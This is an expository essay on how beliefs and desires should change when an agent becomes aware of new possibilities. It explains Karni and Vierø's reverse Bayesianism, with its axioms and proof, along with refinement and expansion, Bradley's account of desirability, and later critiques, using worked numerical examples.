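# Awareness Growth and Reverse Bayesianism: Beliefs and Desires When New Possibilities Come into View

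## What awareness growth is and why ordinary updating does not cover it

An agent's awareness grows when the agent begins to consider propositions or distinctions it had not considered before. Most work in decision theory and the theory of rational belief assumes an agent who is already aware of every relevant possibility and is unsure only which of them is true. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley (2015) regards the standard Bayesian theory as essentially correct for an agent who can frame a decision this way. For an agent who cannot, he calls it "not false, but inapplicable".

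Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the gap with a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus or keep uprooting it by hand, and she thinks carefully about how likely the moth is to succeed. She doesn't consider that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest itself. (The real moth, which Australians released in the 1920s, did wipe out the cactus, but some other imported predators turned out worse.) If this possibility later occurs to her, she needs a credence for it, may have to change the credences she already had, and may want the release less than she did.

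The best-known proposal for the belief half of this problem is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived from assumptions about choice. It keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If the conservationist thought success nine times as likely as failure, she should still think so. Bradley extends the idea to desires. Both proposals are modelled on the ordinary Bayesian account of learning, so that account needs explaining first.

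### Credence and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. The propositions an agent has credences in form an algebra, which is a set that contains a tautology and a contradiction, and contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability: the tautology has probability 1, the contradiction has probability 0, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

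Suppose the agent learns that some proposition A in the algebra is true, and learns nothing stronger. The Bayesian rule for this case is conditionalisation. The new credence in any proposition B is the old credence in B given A. With P_A for the credences after learning A:

P_A(B) = P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0.

Aronowitz gives an example in *The Problem of New Theories*. Someone has a credence of 0.5 that there are pears in the fridge. Their credence that their roommate went shopping is about 0.5 overall, about 0.8 if there are pears, and about 0.2 if there are not. The four combinations therefore have credences of 0.4 (pears and a trip), 0.1 (pears and no trip), 0.1 (no pears and a trip), and 0.4 (no pears and no trip). The person then opens the fridge and sees pears, which rules out the two combinations without pears. The remaining two add up to 0.5, so dividing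 each by 0.5 brings the total back to 1. The credence in a shopping trip is now 0.8.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, break the rule into two parts:

- Certainty: P_A(A) = 1.
- Rigidity: P_A(B | A) = P(B | A) for every B in the algebra.

Certainty and Rigidity are together equivalent to conditionalisation. If the agent is certain of A, its credence in B is the same as its credence in B given A. That is, P_A(B) = P_A(B | A), which by Rigidity equals P(B | A). Conversely, substituting A for B in the rule gives Certainty, and Rigidity then follows.

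Certainty governs what the experience changed directly, and Rigidity preserves the attitudes that the agent has no reason to change, so together they form a conservative policy for changing attitudes. Richard Jeffrey showed in 1965 that Bayesians can drop Certainty and keep Rigidity when an experience, such as a glimpse in bad light, makes A more probable without settling it. Rigidity also preserves certain probability ratios. If B and C each imply A, conditionalising on A divides both their probabilities by P(A), so the ratio between them stays the same. In the fridge example, a trip was four times as likely as no trip among the combinations with pears, both before and after the door opened. Reverse Bayesianism applies this property in the other direction, from a smaller set of possibilities to a larger one.

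### Where conditionalisation stops

In Aronowitz's story, it then occurs to the person that the pears might come from a farm, since they still have leaves on them and no stickers. Perhaps Nina, a friend who grows pears, has paid a surprise visit. The person can't accommodate this thought by striking out any of the four combinations, because none of them included Nina or distinguished farm pears from shop pears.

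Conditionalising on A sets the new credence in B to P(A & B) / P(A), which has a value only when A and B both belong to the algebra on which P is defined. The new credence function is defined on the same propositions as the old one, so an agent cannot acquire a credence in a proposition that was missing at the start, however many times they conditionalise.

Writing down a larger algebra from the beginning, with the agent's old one inside it, does not solve this problem. Let T* be the old tautology, the proposition that one of the possibilities the agent originally recognised obtains. The agent was certain of T*. Let N be a new possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones, as a visit from Nina is incompatible with "the roommate shopped" and "no one shopped" if those were meant to cover every case. Since N implies that T* is false, P(N) = 0. Learning any A with positive probability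 leaves N's probability at zero: P(N | A) = P(N & A) / P(A) = 0. If the agent were to learn N itself, the formula would require dividing by zero. Jeffrey's generalisation doesn't help, because it also calculates new credences from old conditional ones. Steele and Stefánsson leave open what an agent should do on learning something to which it gave credence zero.

The farm pears raise a different difficulty, because the agent never had a probability for the pears coming from a farm. Farm pears are still pears, so the agent's old certainties do not exclude them, and they could have a positive probability in the larger algebra. But the modeller would have to supply that probability.

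Some philosophers read conditionalisation as a rule for how credences should actually change, and others as a rule for how an agent should now plan to respond to learning something. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the planning version has no obvious counterpart for awareness growth, since nobody can plan a response to a particular proposition they cannot entertain. For readers who distrust rules that bind an agent across time, they suggest a weaker interpretation, on which the rule describes what it is for credences to be stable and an agent who departs from it need not be irrational.

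Philosophers first approached awareness growth through the philosophy of science, as the problem of new theories. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), Clark Glymour took the aim of confirmation theory to be a true account of the principles that guide scientific argument. By Aronowitz's account, he foresaw the reply that an ideal Bayesian "would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", and answered that accepting it means giving up on explaining how even ideal scientists argue. John Earman returned to the problem in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). He considered confining Bayesian rules to the periods between scientific revolutions, but objected that if every new theory counts as a revolution, then revolutions "occur with monotonous frequency" and the rules apply to almost nothing. Aronowitz separates two questions that the older discussion conflated. The first is how to fit a new hypothesis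 in among one's credences, and the second is whether thinking of it was itself rational learning. The rules that Karni, Vierø and Bradley propose address the first question.

### Refinement and expansion

Steele and Stefánsson use a trip to the cinema to show how Nina's case differs from that of the farm pears. You are deciding whether to see tonight's foreign film, and you cannot find out in advance which film it is. You have thought of two languages it might be in and two genres it might belong to.

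| Before | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **French** | French & Thriller | French & Comedy |
| **German** | German & Thriller | German & Comedy |

Then you remember that your French and German are poor, and that your enjoyment will depend on how difficult the dialogue is. Each of the four old possibilities splits in two.

| After refinement | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **French & High difficulty** | French & Thriller & High | French & Comedy & High |
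| **French & Low difficulty** | French & Thriller & Low | French & Comedy & Low |
| **German & High difficulty** | German & Thriller & High | German & Comedy & High |
| **German & Low difficulty** | German & Thriller & Low | German & Comedy & Low |

This kind of awareness growth, which divides old possibilities into finer ones, is called refinement. "Thriller or comedy" still covers every case, as before. Refinement need not divide every possibility in the table. If the question of difficulty arose only for French, the two German possibilities would stay undivided.

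Suppose instead that, starting from the first table, you realise the film could be a drama.

| After expansion | Thriller | Comedy | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **French** | French & Thriller | French & Comedy | French & Drama (new) |
| **German** | German & Thriller | German & Comedy | German & Drama (new) |

This is expansion, awareness growth that adds possibilities incompatible with all the old ones. There are genres besides thriller and comedy, which you had thought were the only ones. The old tautology T*, "thriller or comedy", is now an ordinary proposition that may be false, whereas after the refinement it is still the tautology.

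*Beyond Uncertainty* makes the difference between expansion and refinement exact by counting. It describes each possibility by the simple propositions that are true in it, so "French & Thriller" has length two. Growth is a pure expansion if there are more possibilities than before and none has become longer, as when the four cells become six. It is a pure refinement if there are more possibilities and at least some of them are longer, as when four cells of length two become eight of length three. An agent can undergo both at once, for example by thinking of dramas and of difficulty at the same time.

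Whether a new thought refines or expands an agent's possibilities can depend on what she had already assumed. The thought that the moth might become a pest refines the conservationist's possibilities if she had never considered the question, but expands them if she had tacitly assumed that it would not. Some theorists prefer to treat all awareness growth as refinement. They give the agent a catch-all proposition from the start, meaning "something I have not thought of", which later discoveries divide up.

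### What unawareness is not

A filmgoer who has thought of French and German, but cannot tell which the film will be, is uncertain and might have credences of 1/3 and 2/3. The same filmgoer has not thought of dramas, and so has no credence about them at all, high or low. Steele and Stefánsson give a historical example of the same thing. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the main alternative was imported coal, and the people responsible did not consider the effect of burning coal on the climate, even as an unlikely possibility. Scientists had described the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but few people knew that emissions were doing harm until the 1970s.

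Giving a proposition credence zero is different from being unaware of it. Someone who has considered a drama and ruled it out has an opinion about dramas, and will refuse to pay anything for a bet on one. The difference can disappear in a model, because a modeller who knows more than the agent may record the agent's ignorance as an implicit zero. Steele and Stefánsson discuss this device but don't use it, because they want to follow the reasoning from the agent's point of view, where there is no such proposition. Taking the zero at face value would also mean that the new possibility could never become credible, by the argument of the previous pages.

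Inattention is harder to separate from unawareness. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, discusses it in reply to the philosopher Anna Mahtani, who had objected that people can have attitudes to things they are not thinking about. He proposes a model with four layers. The core contains the prospects a person is paying attention to. The second layer contains those the person has an opinion on without attending to it. Bradley believed that there was milk in his fridge, for instance, but only noticed the belief when writing about it. The third contains possibilities the person could easily conceive of but has formed no view about, such as whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges. The outermost layer contains everything the person is strictly unaware of. Nobody can give an example of their own unawareness, only of other people's. The ancient Egyptians,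 for example, had no opinion on which smartphone has the longest battery life, and lacked the concepts to form one.

Bradley suggests that the word "unawareness" should perhaps cover only the outermost layer. Steele and Stefánsson use it much more broadly. For them, an agent is aware of a possibility in a given decision only if she could factor it in at the time, without gathering evidence or reflecting further, so absent-mindedness counts as limited awareness too. Their reason is that a consideration one has overlooked and a consideration one could not have understood are equally absent from the decision. That is reasonable as far as the decision goes, but the difference between the two affects how much the examples prove. Anyone who goes to the cinema has heard of dramas and very likely has a rough idea of how common they are, so an intuition about the filmgoer's new credences may draw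 on old knowledge that an ancient Egyptian would not have. Bradley accepts that many examples in the literature are of this intermediate kind. He would rather begin with cases in which the agent becomes aware of a new possibility without getting any information about it, to separate the effect of awareness from the effect of evidence.

Mahtani concludes, more radically, that an agent can already have a credence in a proposition it has never consciously considered, in which case there is nothing to extend. On the view she favours, to have a credence is to have certain dispositions, such as to accept some bets and refuse others, and an agent can have these dispositions without having considered the proposition. Bradley's counterexample is a person who has never heard of quetzals but happens to be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q", and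 so would bet at even odds that quetzals can fly. It would be odd to conclude that this person already has a credence of one half that quetzals can fly, and odder still to say that the person ought to adopt that credence on finding out what a quetzal is.

### Two ways of modelling desire

What an agent wants also depends on which possibilities it has in view, and decision theorists represent this in two main ways. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage gave belief and desire different objects, attaching probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that his states are features of the world outside the agent's control, his outcomes (or consequences) are the things that matter to the agent, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The expected utility of an act f is the sum,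 over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)).

Bradley gives an example in which you have an appointment and can walk or take the bus. Walking makes you a little late whatever the traffic, with a utility of −1. The bus has a utility of 1 if traffic is light and −2 if it is heavy. If the probability of heavy traffic is 0.5, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so you should take it. Walking becomes the better choice once the probability of heavy traffic exceeds two thirds.

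Savage's theory requires an outcome to be worth the same in whatever state it comes about. If lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough to be an outcome, and Savage's remedy is to include the weather in it. Outcomes are therefore supposed to specify everything the agent cares about. An agent who notices a new distinction and finds that it matters discovers that its outcomes never did so. Savage knew that real people work with simplified "small worlds", and admitted that he could give no precise criteria for choosing them.

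In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a variant in which an act yields, in each state, a lottery with known odds over outcomes. Karni and Vierø work in this setting and construct their states from acts and outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson stress that, as a result, the new states that arise when the agent's awareness expands are inherently incompatible with the old ones.

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker did away with the division. In their framework every proposition with positive probability has a desirability as well, including the propositions that describe the agent's own acts. The desirability V of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, with weights that reflect how likely each way is if the proposition holds. If A₁, …, Aₙ are mutually exclusive and together exhaust A, then

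V(A) = V(A₁) × P(A₁ | A) + … + V(Aₙ) × P(Aₙ | A).

By convention the tautology has desirability 0, so a proposition with positive desirability is better than the agent's prospects as a whole, and one with negative desirability is worse. Here is the first cinema table again, with German twice as likely as French and desirabilities chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **French** | P = 1/6, V = 5 | P = 1/6, V = 1 |
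| **German** | P = 1/3, V = −1 | P = 1/3, V = −2 |

Given that the film is French, thriller and comedy are equally likely, so V(French) = ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. In the same way, V(German) = −1.5. The tautology's value is ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × (−1.5) = 0, as it should be. A thriller is twice as likely to be German as French, so V(Thriller) = ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × (−1) = 1. A change in credence can change these values even if the agent likes each combination as much as before. If the agent came to think that a thriller was as likely to be French as German, V(Thriller) would rise to 2.

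Bradley also uses a conditional form of desirability, V(B | A) = V(A & B) − V(A), which measures the difference that B makes given A. A thriller adds 5 − 3 = 2 to an evening of French film, but only −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5 to an evening of German film.

The framework suits agents with limited awareness because they can describe a decision at whatever level of detail they have reached. "French" has a desirability whether or not anyone has thought of the difficulty of the dialogue. But Bolker's theorem, which shows when an agent's preferences fit the formula, assumes an algebra in which every proposition divides into finer ones without end. Bradley concedes that this assumption is awkward in a theory for bounded agents.

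Expansion can also shift the zero point of the desirability scale. The tautology covers all the possibilities the agent currently recognises, and its desirability is always 0. When the filmgoer becomes aware of dramas, the tautology covers them too. Unless dramas are exactly as desirable to the filmgoer as the old prospects were on average, the zero point has to move, and the numbers for French thrillers and German comedies change even if the filmgoer likes them just as much as before.

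## Karni and Vierø's derivation of reverse Bayesianism from choices

Economists often work out what people believe from what they choose. If someone is indifferent between a bet on rain and a lottery ticket with a 30 percent chance of the same prize, their credence in rain is presumably 0.3. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010, final version 2013), Karni and Vierø apply this method to an agent who makes a discovery. They make assumptions about how her choices before and after the discovery are related, and prove from them that her credences in the old possibilities must keep their ratios.

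Part of the motivation comes from consumer theory. In their sequel, *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that complete knowledge of a consumer's preferences among n goods implies nothing about that consumer's preferences once there are n + 1. They want a theory in which the old preferences carry at least some information about the new ones.

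### States made from acts and consequences

Karni and Vierø construct the set of states from the acts the agent thinks she could perform and the consequences she thinks an act could have, whereas most decision theorists take the set as given. Each state specifies which consequence every act would have, so m acts and n consequences give nᵐ states.

The conservationist with the prickly pear has two acts, releasing the moth and uprooting the cactus by hand, and at first she recognises two consequences, cleared land and infested land. That gives her 2² = 4 states, one for each cell of the table. The credences are invented.

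| | Uprooting would clear the land | Uprooting would leave it infested |
|---|---|---|
| **The moth would clear the land** | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| **The moth would leave it infested** | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Her credence that the moth would work is 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.9, and her credence that uprooting would work is 0.4. If cleared land has a utility of 1 and infested land a utility of 0, these credences are also the expected utilities of the two acts, so she plans to release the moth.

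Now she realises that an act could destroy the native plants. With three consequences and two acts, there are 3² = 9 states. The four old states remain, and in each of the five new ones at least one act destroys the native plants. None of the five is compatible with any of the old four, so this is an expansion. One of Karni and Vierø's historical examples is syphilis. Europeans had long known that sex could transmit disease, but after Columbus's voyages it could also transmit syphilis, which nobody in Europe had considered before.

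Suppose instead that she hears of a new herbicide, which could leave the land either cleared or infested. Each state now specifies the consequences of three acts, so there are 2³ = 8 states. The old state "the moth would work and uprooting would fail" has become two states, one in which the herbicide works and one in which it doesn't. The other three old states have divided in the same way, so this is a refinement. Karni and Vierø compare this to the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi achieved in 1942. It was a new way of producing electricity and explosions, two outcomes that everyone already knew about.

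In this model, only a new act can refine the states. The filmgoer who starts thinking about the difficulty of the dialogue has not discovered a new act, so the model cannot directly represent that thought. A new act also divides every state at once, so the model cannot directly represent a refinement that affects only the French films either.

A third kind of discovery adds no states. Suppose the conservationist was originally certain that the moth would work, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the two cells of the top row and zero in the bottom row. Karni and Vierø call the bottom two states null. In terms of choice, a state is null if the agent never cares what an act would give her in it. They call the full list of states the conceivable state space, and the non-null states the feasible state space. If a report from another country then convinces her that the moth can fail, she has discovered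 a link between a known act and a known consequence. There are still four conceivable states, but the two in the bottom row are no longer null.

Their example of a new link is yellow fever. French doctors working on the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying the disease bred in the bowls. Karni and Vierø interpret unawareness of a link as the belief that it is impossible. That hardly fits the doctors, who more likely never considered the connection. Their model can't distinguish the two cases, because it counts every combination of a known act with a known consequence as conceivable.

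### The axioms

Choices between releasing the moth and uprooting the cactus are far too few to reveal four separate credences. Karni and Vierø therefore give the agent preferences over a much larger set of conceivable acts. These are Anscombe-Aumann acts, which assign a lottery to each state, and they work like bets on what the real acts would do. The prizes must come from the same list of consequences, so the prize for winning a bet is cleared land.

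At each level of awareness, the agent satisfies five standard axioms:

- She can rank all acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- No act is infinitely better or worse than another.
- Mixing two acts with a third act, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- Replacing a lottery with a better one, in an event that is not null, makes an act better.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.

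Anscombe and Aumann proved that such an agent maximises expected utility. Her probabilities P are unique, and her utility function u is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. But these five axioms apply to one moment at a time, so an agent who satisfied only them could adopt any credences she liked after a discovery.

Write ≽ for "is at least as good as" before the discovery, and ≽+ for the same relation after it. The axiom of invariant risk preferences requires that, for all lotteries p and q over consequences the agent knew both before and after,

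p ≽ q if and only if p ≽+ q.

If the conservationist also recognised "partly cleared" as a consequence, for example, she might prefer it to an even chance of cleared or infested land. The axiom requires her to keep this preference after she learns about the danger to native plants.

The other new axiom, awareness consistency, concerns acts whose results depend on the state. Let S be the set of old feasible states and S+ the set of new ones. Take any two old acts f and g, and extend them to acts f+ and g+ on the larger space so that

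- f+ = f and g+ = g in every state in S, and
- f+ = g+ in every state that is in S+ but not in S.

The axiom then requires that f ≽ g if and only if f+ ≽+ g+. If two acts have the same results in all the new states, the new states should make no difference to the choice between them. Karni and Vierø point out the resemblance to Savage's sure-thing principle, by which an agent should ignore any states in which two acts have the same result.

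New links need the same axiom, except that the extra states were already on the list and were null. New acts need a different version because they divide each old state s into a set of finer states, E(s). This version, projection consistency, covers pairs of acts that differ only in two old states, s and s′. The agent must rank them in the same way as two new acts that differ in the corresponding way on E(s) and E(s′).

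### How the axioms fix the ratios

The proof for new consequences starts from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, by which the agent has a utility function u and probabilities P before the discovery, and u+ and P+ after it. Invariant risk preferences imply that u and u+ rank all lotteries over the old consequences in the same way. Two utility functions that do so can differ only in their zero and unit on those consequences, so we can choose the zero and unit of u+ to make it equal to u on every old consequence.

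Next, take acts f, g, f+ and g+ as in awareness consistency. Since f+ and g+ agree in all the new states, those terms cancel when we compare their expected utilities. What remains is a sum over the old states:

f+ ≽+ g+ if and only if Σ P+(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P+(s) u(g(s)).

Before the discovery, the agent compared f and g in the same way but with different weights:

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(g(s)).

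Awareness consistency makes these two comparisons agree for every choice of f and g. Since the probabilities that represent a set of preferences are unique, the weights P+(s) must be proportional to the weights P(s). The old weights add up to 1 and the new ones to P+(S), so

P(s) = P+(s) / P+(S), and therefore P(s) / P(s′) = P+(s) / P+(s′), for all s and s′ in S.

S is the old tautology T*, so the agent's old credences are her new credences conditional on T*. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because an agent who started with the larger awareness and then learned T* would arrive at the old credences by ordinary conditionalisation.

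For example, the conservationist has a credence of 0.54 in the state s, where the moth would work and uprooting would fail. She is therefore indifferent between a bet that gives her cleared land in s and infested land in any other state, and a ticket with a 54 percent chance of cleared land. She then realises that the moth could destroy native plants. Suppose the bet now gives her the ticket in every new state (those outside T*). By awareness consistency, she should still be indifferent. The ticket is worth 0.54, and the bet is worth P+(s) + 0.54 × (1 − P+(T*)) under her new credences P+, so the two are equal only if P+(s) = 0.54 × P+(T*).

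Suppose she now has a credence of 0.2 that the moth would destroy native plants, and is sure that uprooting would not destroy them. Each old credence shrinks by a fifth.

| | Uprooting: cleared | Uprooting: infested | Uprooting: native plants lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moth: cleared** | 0.288 | 0.432 | 0 |
| **Moth: infested** | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0 |
| **Moth: native plants lost** | x | 0.2 − x | 0 |

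The moth is still nine times as likely to clear the land as to leave it infested (0.72 against 0.08). The theorem does not determine x, her credence that the moth would destroy native plants and uprooting would work.

Becoming aware of the herbicide takes no probability away from the old possibilities. Projection consistency implies that the ratio of P+(E(s)) to P+(E(s′)) equals the ratio of P(s) to P(s′). Together, the events E(s) cover all the new states, so their probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of the old states did. Therefore P+(E(s)) = P(s). The old state with a credence of 0.54 divides into two whose credences add up to 0.54, perhaps 0.27 each or 0.4 and 0.14. Karni and Vierø contrast this with David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's 2010 model, in which describing an event in finer detail can raise or lower its total probability.

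The earlier example of the conservationist who was certain that the moth would work, and had credences of 0.4 and 0.6, illustrates the new link. If she now gives failure a credence of 0.1, her old credences shrink to 0.36 and 0.54, and the two formerly null states share the remaining 0.1. If she later became certain again that the moth could not fail, conditionalisation would return her to 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4 and 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

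### What stays fixed about values

The theorem says that the utility of every old consequence stays the same. This is closer to an assumption than a result about values, since the invariant risk preferences axiom already requires the agent's tastes for old consequences not to change. The theorem's conclusion about beliefs is more of a discovery, because none of the axioms is stated in terms of probability.

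Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, proved that the axiom is redundant, because it follows from awareness consistency together with the expected-utility axioms. Let p and q be lotteries over old consequences, and let r be some lottery. Let one act yield p in every old state and another yield q in every old state, with both yielding r in every new state. By awareness consistency, the agent weakly prefers the first act to the second if and only if p ≽ q. By the fourth standard axiom, the agent has this preference if and only if p ≽+ q.

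So awareness consistency already contains the assumption about tastes. Anyone who thinks that a discovery can change how much an agent cares about familiar things has to reject that axiom, and with it this proof of the probability rule. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested whether people's risk preferences stay the same and could not reject the hypothesis that they do. The axioms also assume that "cleared land" refers to the same consequence before and after the discovery, which is debatable if the agent had never considered what else might happen on that land.

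The agent's evaluation of her acts can change greatly even though u does not. Suppose the loss of native plants has a utility of −4. With a credence of 0.2 in that loss, the expected utility of releasing the moth is 0.72 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.2 × (−4) = −0.08, down from 0.9. Uprooting is worth between 0.32 and 0.52, depending on x, so she now prefers it. With a credence of 0.05 in the loss, releasing the moth would be worth 0.655 and would still be better. The theorem doesn't constrain the utility of a new consequence, so the −4 is as much a free choice as the 0.2.

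Learning about the herbicide can't change how the conservationist ranks the moth against uprooting, though the herbicide may turn out to be better than both. As Karni and Vierø explain, the results of the old acts depend only on the old states, whose probabilities haven't changed.

### How much probability the new states get

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new events, but they deny that this is a serious limitation, since standard Bayesian theory doesn't specify where the prior should come from either. Savage infers the prior from the agent's preferences, and Karni and Vierø propose to infer the new probabilities from the agent's preferences after the discovery. Their theory then implies the old probabilities.

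The formal parallel is exact, but it is less comforting in practice. A Bayesian who knows an agent's prior can calculate in advance how the agent will respond to any evidence. But knowing the conservationist's credences before the discovery isn't enough to calculate whether she will still release the moth, because that depends on the number the theory leaves open. Her new preferences reveal that number, but by then there is little left to predict about that choice.

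The gap also affects possibilities that seem unrelated to the discovery. Her credence that uprooting would clear the land was 0.4. After she learns about the danger from the moth, it is 0.288 + 0.032 + x, which can be anything from 0.32 to 0.52. The rule preserves the old credence only conditional on the moth not destroying native plants.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that partly settles what reverse Bayesianism leaves open. They define an act event as the set of states in which a particular act has a particular consequence, such as "the moth clears the land". Act independence requires the act events of different acts to be probabilistically independent after the discovery. The probability of a state is then the product of the probabilities of the act events it belongs to, and the agent only has to decide how likely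 the new act events are.

For the conservationist this gives x = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and her credence that uprooting would work stays at 0.4. With the new link, the 0.1 she gives to the moth's failure divides into 0.04 and 0.06, which completes the first table. If she thinks the herbicide has an even chance of working, each old state divides into two equally probable states. When a new consequence could follow from either of two acts, with probabilities α and β, each old state keeps (1 − α)(1 − β) of its probability, and the state in which both acts have the new consequence gets αβ.

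Whether act independence is a reasonable assumption depends on the acts. In Chakravarty and colleagues' examples, whether fracking contaminates groundwater is probably independent of whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risk of catching HIV from a shared needle is not independent of the risk from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common the virus is. The moth and uprooting might well both do better in a dry year. The assumption also applies to the old acts, so an agent who already thought that the moth and uprooting tended to succeed together could not both satisfy it and keep her old ratios.

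Without act independence, the agent needs to know how the acts are correlated. For a new act that has a certain consequence with probability δ, Chakravarty and colleagues show that the part of an old state s in which it has that consequence gets a probability of

δP(s) + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)P(s)(1 − P(s))),

where ρ is the correlation between that consequence and the old state. Suppose that the herbicide has an even chance of working, and that its success has a correlation of 0.2 with the state in which the moth works and uprooting fails. The part of that state in which the herbicide also works then gets about 0.32 instead of 0.27. New consequences are harder. If a new consequence could follow from several acts, the agent also needs the probability that several of them would have it together. An agent who has only just thought of a possibility is unlikely to have an opinion about that.

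The freedom to choose the new probabilities can even make an agent appear to break the rule. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers an agent who is not quite sure which credences to have and adopts the ones she thinks most likely to be right. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in giving A and not-A equal probabilities, and 10 percent confident in making A twice as likely as not-A. Then she becomes aware of a new distinction. She considers ten ways to extend the even odds to the finer possibilities and divides her 90 percent equally among them, at 9 percent each. She considers only one way to extend the two-to-one odds, so it keeps the full 10 percent. It is now the most likely candidate, so she adopts it, and her odds on A go from even to two to one.

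Schipper treats this both as a possible criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalisation of it to discoveries that make an agent less confident in how she saw things before. The example depends on her always adopting the most likely candidate. If she averaged over all the candidates, weighting each by her confidence in it, her odds on A would not change.

### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

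In their sequel, Karni and Vierø show that the rule for credences doesn't depend on expected utility theory, which matters because people systematically violate that theory in experiments. They assume only that the agent is probabilistically sophisticated, a notion from the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. Such an agent has definite probabilities for the states and uses them to turn every act into a lottery over consequences, but may rank the lotteries by something other than expected utility.

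Disappointment is one reason to violate awareness consistency. Suppose that act f is certain to bring a middling result, while g brings either the best result or the worst. The agent prefers f because it can't disappoint her. She then discovers a further state in which both acts would bring the worst result. Awareness consistency requires her to go on preferring f, because the two acts have the same result in the new state. But f could now disappoint her too, so she may prefer to try for the best result with g.

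Karni and Vierø allow this change of preference by weakening the consistency axiom. It now covers only comparisons between a bet on a single old state and a lottery with known odds, in which the prizes are the best and worst old consequences. Such comparisons, which include the conservationist's choice between the bet and the 54 percent ticket, are enough to fix the ratios. The agent's ranking of lotteries over old consequences also stays the same, but Karni and Vierø now assume this as a separate axiom. An agent can therefore follow the belief rule and still change which of two acts they prefer, even when the acts differ only in old states.

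### Discoveries that rule out old states

The original theorem assumes that every state the agent thought possible before the discovery is still possible after it. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a generalisation of the first paper, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) drop this assumption. Their historical example is the Michelson–Morley experiment, in which physicists looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the aether on the speed of light and found none. This result ruled out the states in which light behaved as Newtonian mechanics required, among others.

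They also describe an injured athlete who is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He thinks the drug would give him an even chance of competing next month, and that otherwise he will compete next year. Without it, he is certain to be out until next year. So he has two feasible states, each with a credence of 0.5, and the drug can only help. Then he discovers it is highly addictive. If he takes it, he might never compete again, which is a new consequence, and he certainly won't compete next month, because he would be in rehabilitation. One of the old states has become null, and the drug can now only do harm.

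Karni and colleagues restrict awareness consistency to acts that differ only in states the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. Their theorem preserves probability ratios only among those states. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) calls this weaker rule generalised reverse Bayesianism. The rule does not constrain the athlete's new credences, because only one of his old states is left, the one in which he competes next year with or without the drug, and a single state has no ratio to preserve.

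The generalisation allows a discovery to make an old state impossible, but not to make it less likely relative to another old state. Karni and colleagues defend this by pointing out that evidence can refute a hypothesis but can only support it, never prove it, so it is reasonable to drop a refuted state and otherwise keep one's relative beliefs. This makes the rule strangely discontinuous. Suppose the athlete thinks there is still a very slight chance the drug will get him back next month. That state is then not null, and the rule requires him to consider it exactly as likely as the state in which he takes the drug and competes next year. If the slight chance disappears, the ratio of the two probabilities can go straight from one to zero.

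An agent could get around this by first adding the new states and then conditionalising on what the discovery has taught her about the old ones. Karni and colleagues discuss such a procedure for states that become null. It can lead to the same final credences, but the timing may matter. If the athlete has to decide after he realises that the drug could end his career but before he realises that it rules out next month, he may still take it.

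### Objections to the state space

Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original paper, ask what the theory implies about observable choices. They prove that when an agent discovers new consequences, the theory allows her preferences among the acts she can actually perform to change in any way, even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the consequences. An observer who knew that the conservationist preferred cleared land to infested land, and infested land to the loss of native plants, could not rule out either choice after her discovery.

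The ratios do constrain her choices among bets on the states, but many of those bets make little sense. The 54 percent ticket, for example, gives a 54 percent chance of cleared land even in the state where neither the moth nor uprooting would clear it. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls such acts incoherent. With two acts and two consequences, there are sixteen ways to assign a definite consequence to each of the four states, and only four of them are coherent. Any act that yields the same consequence in every state is incoherent, which is awkward for Karni and Vierø because they state invariant risk preferences in terms of acts that yield the same lottery in every state.

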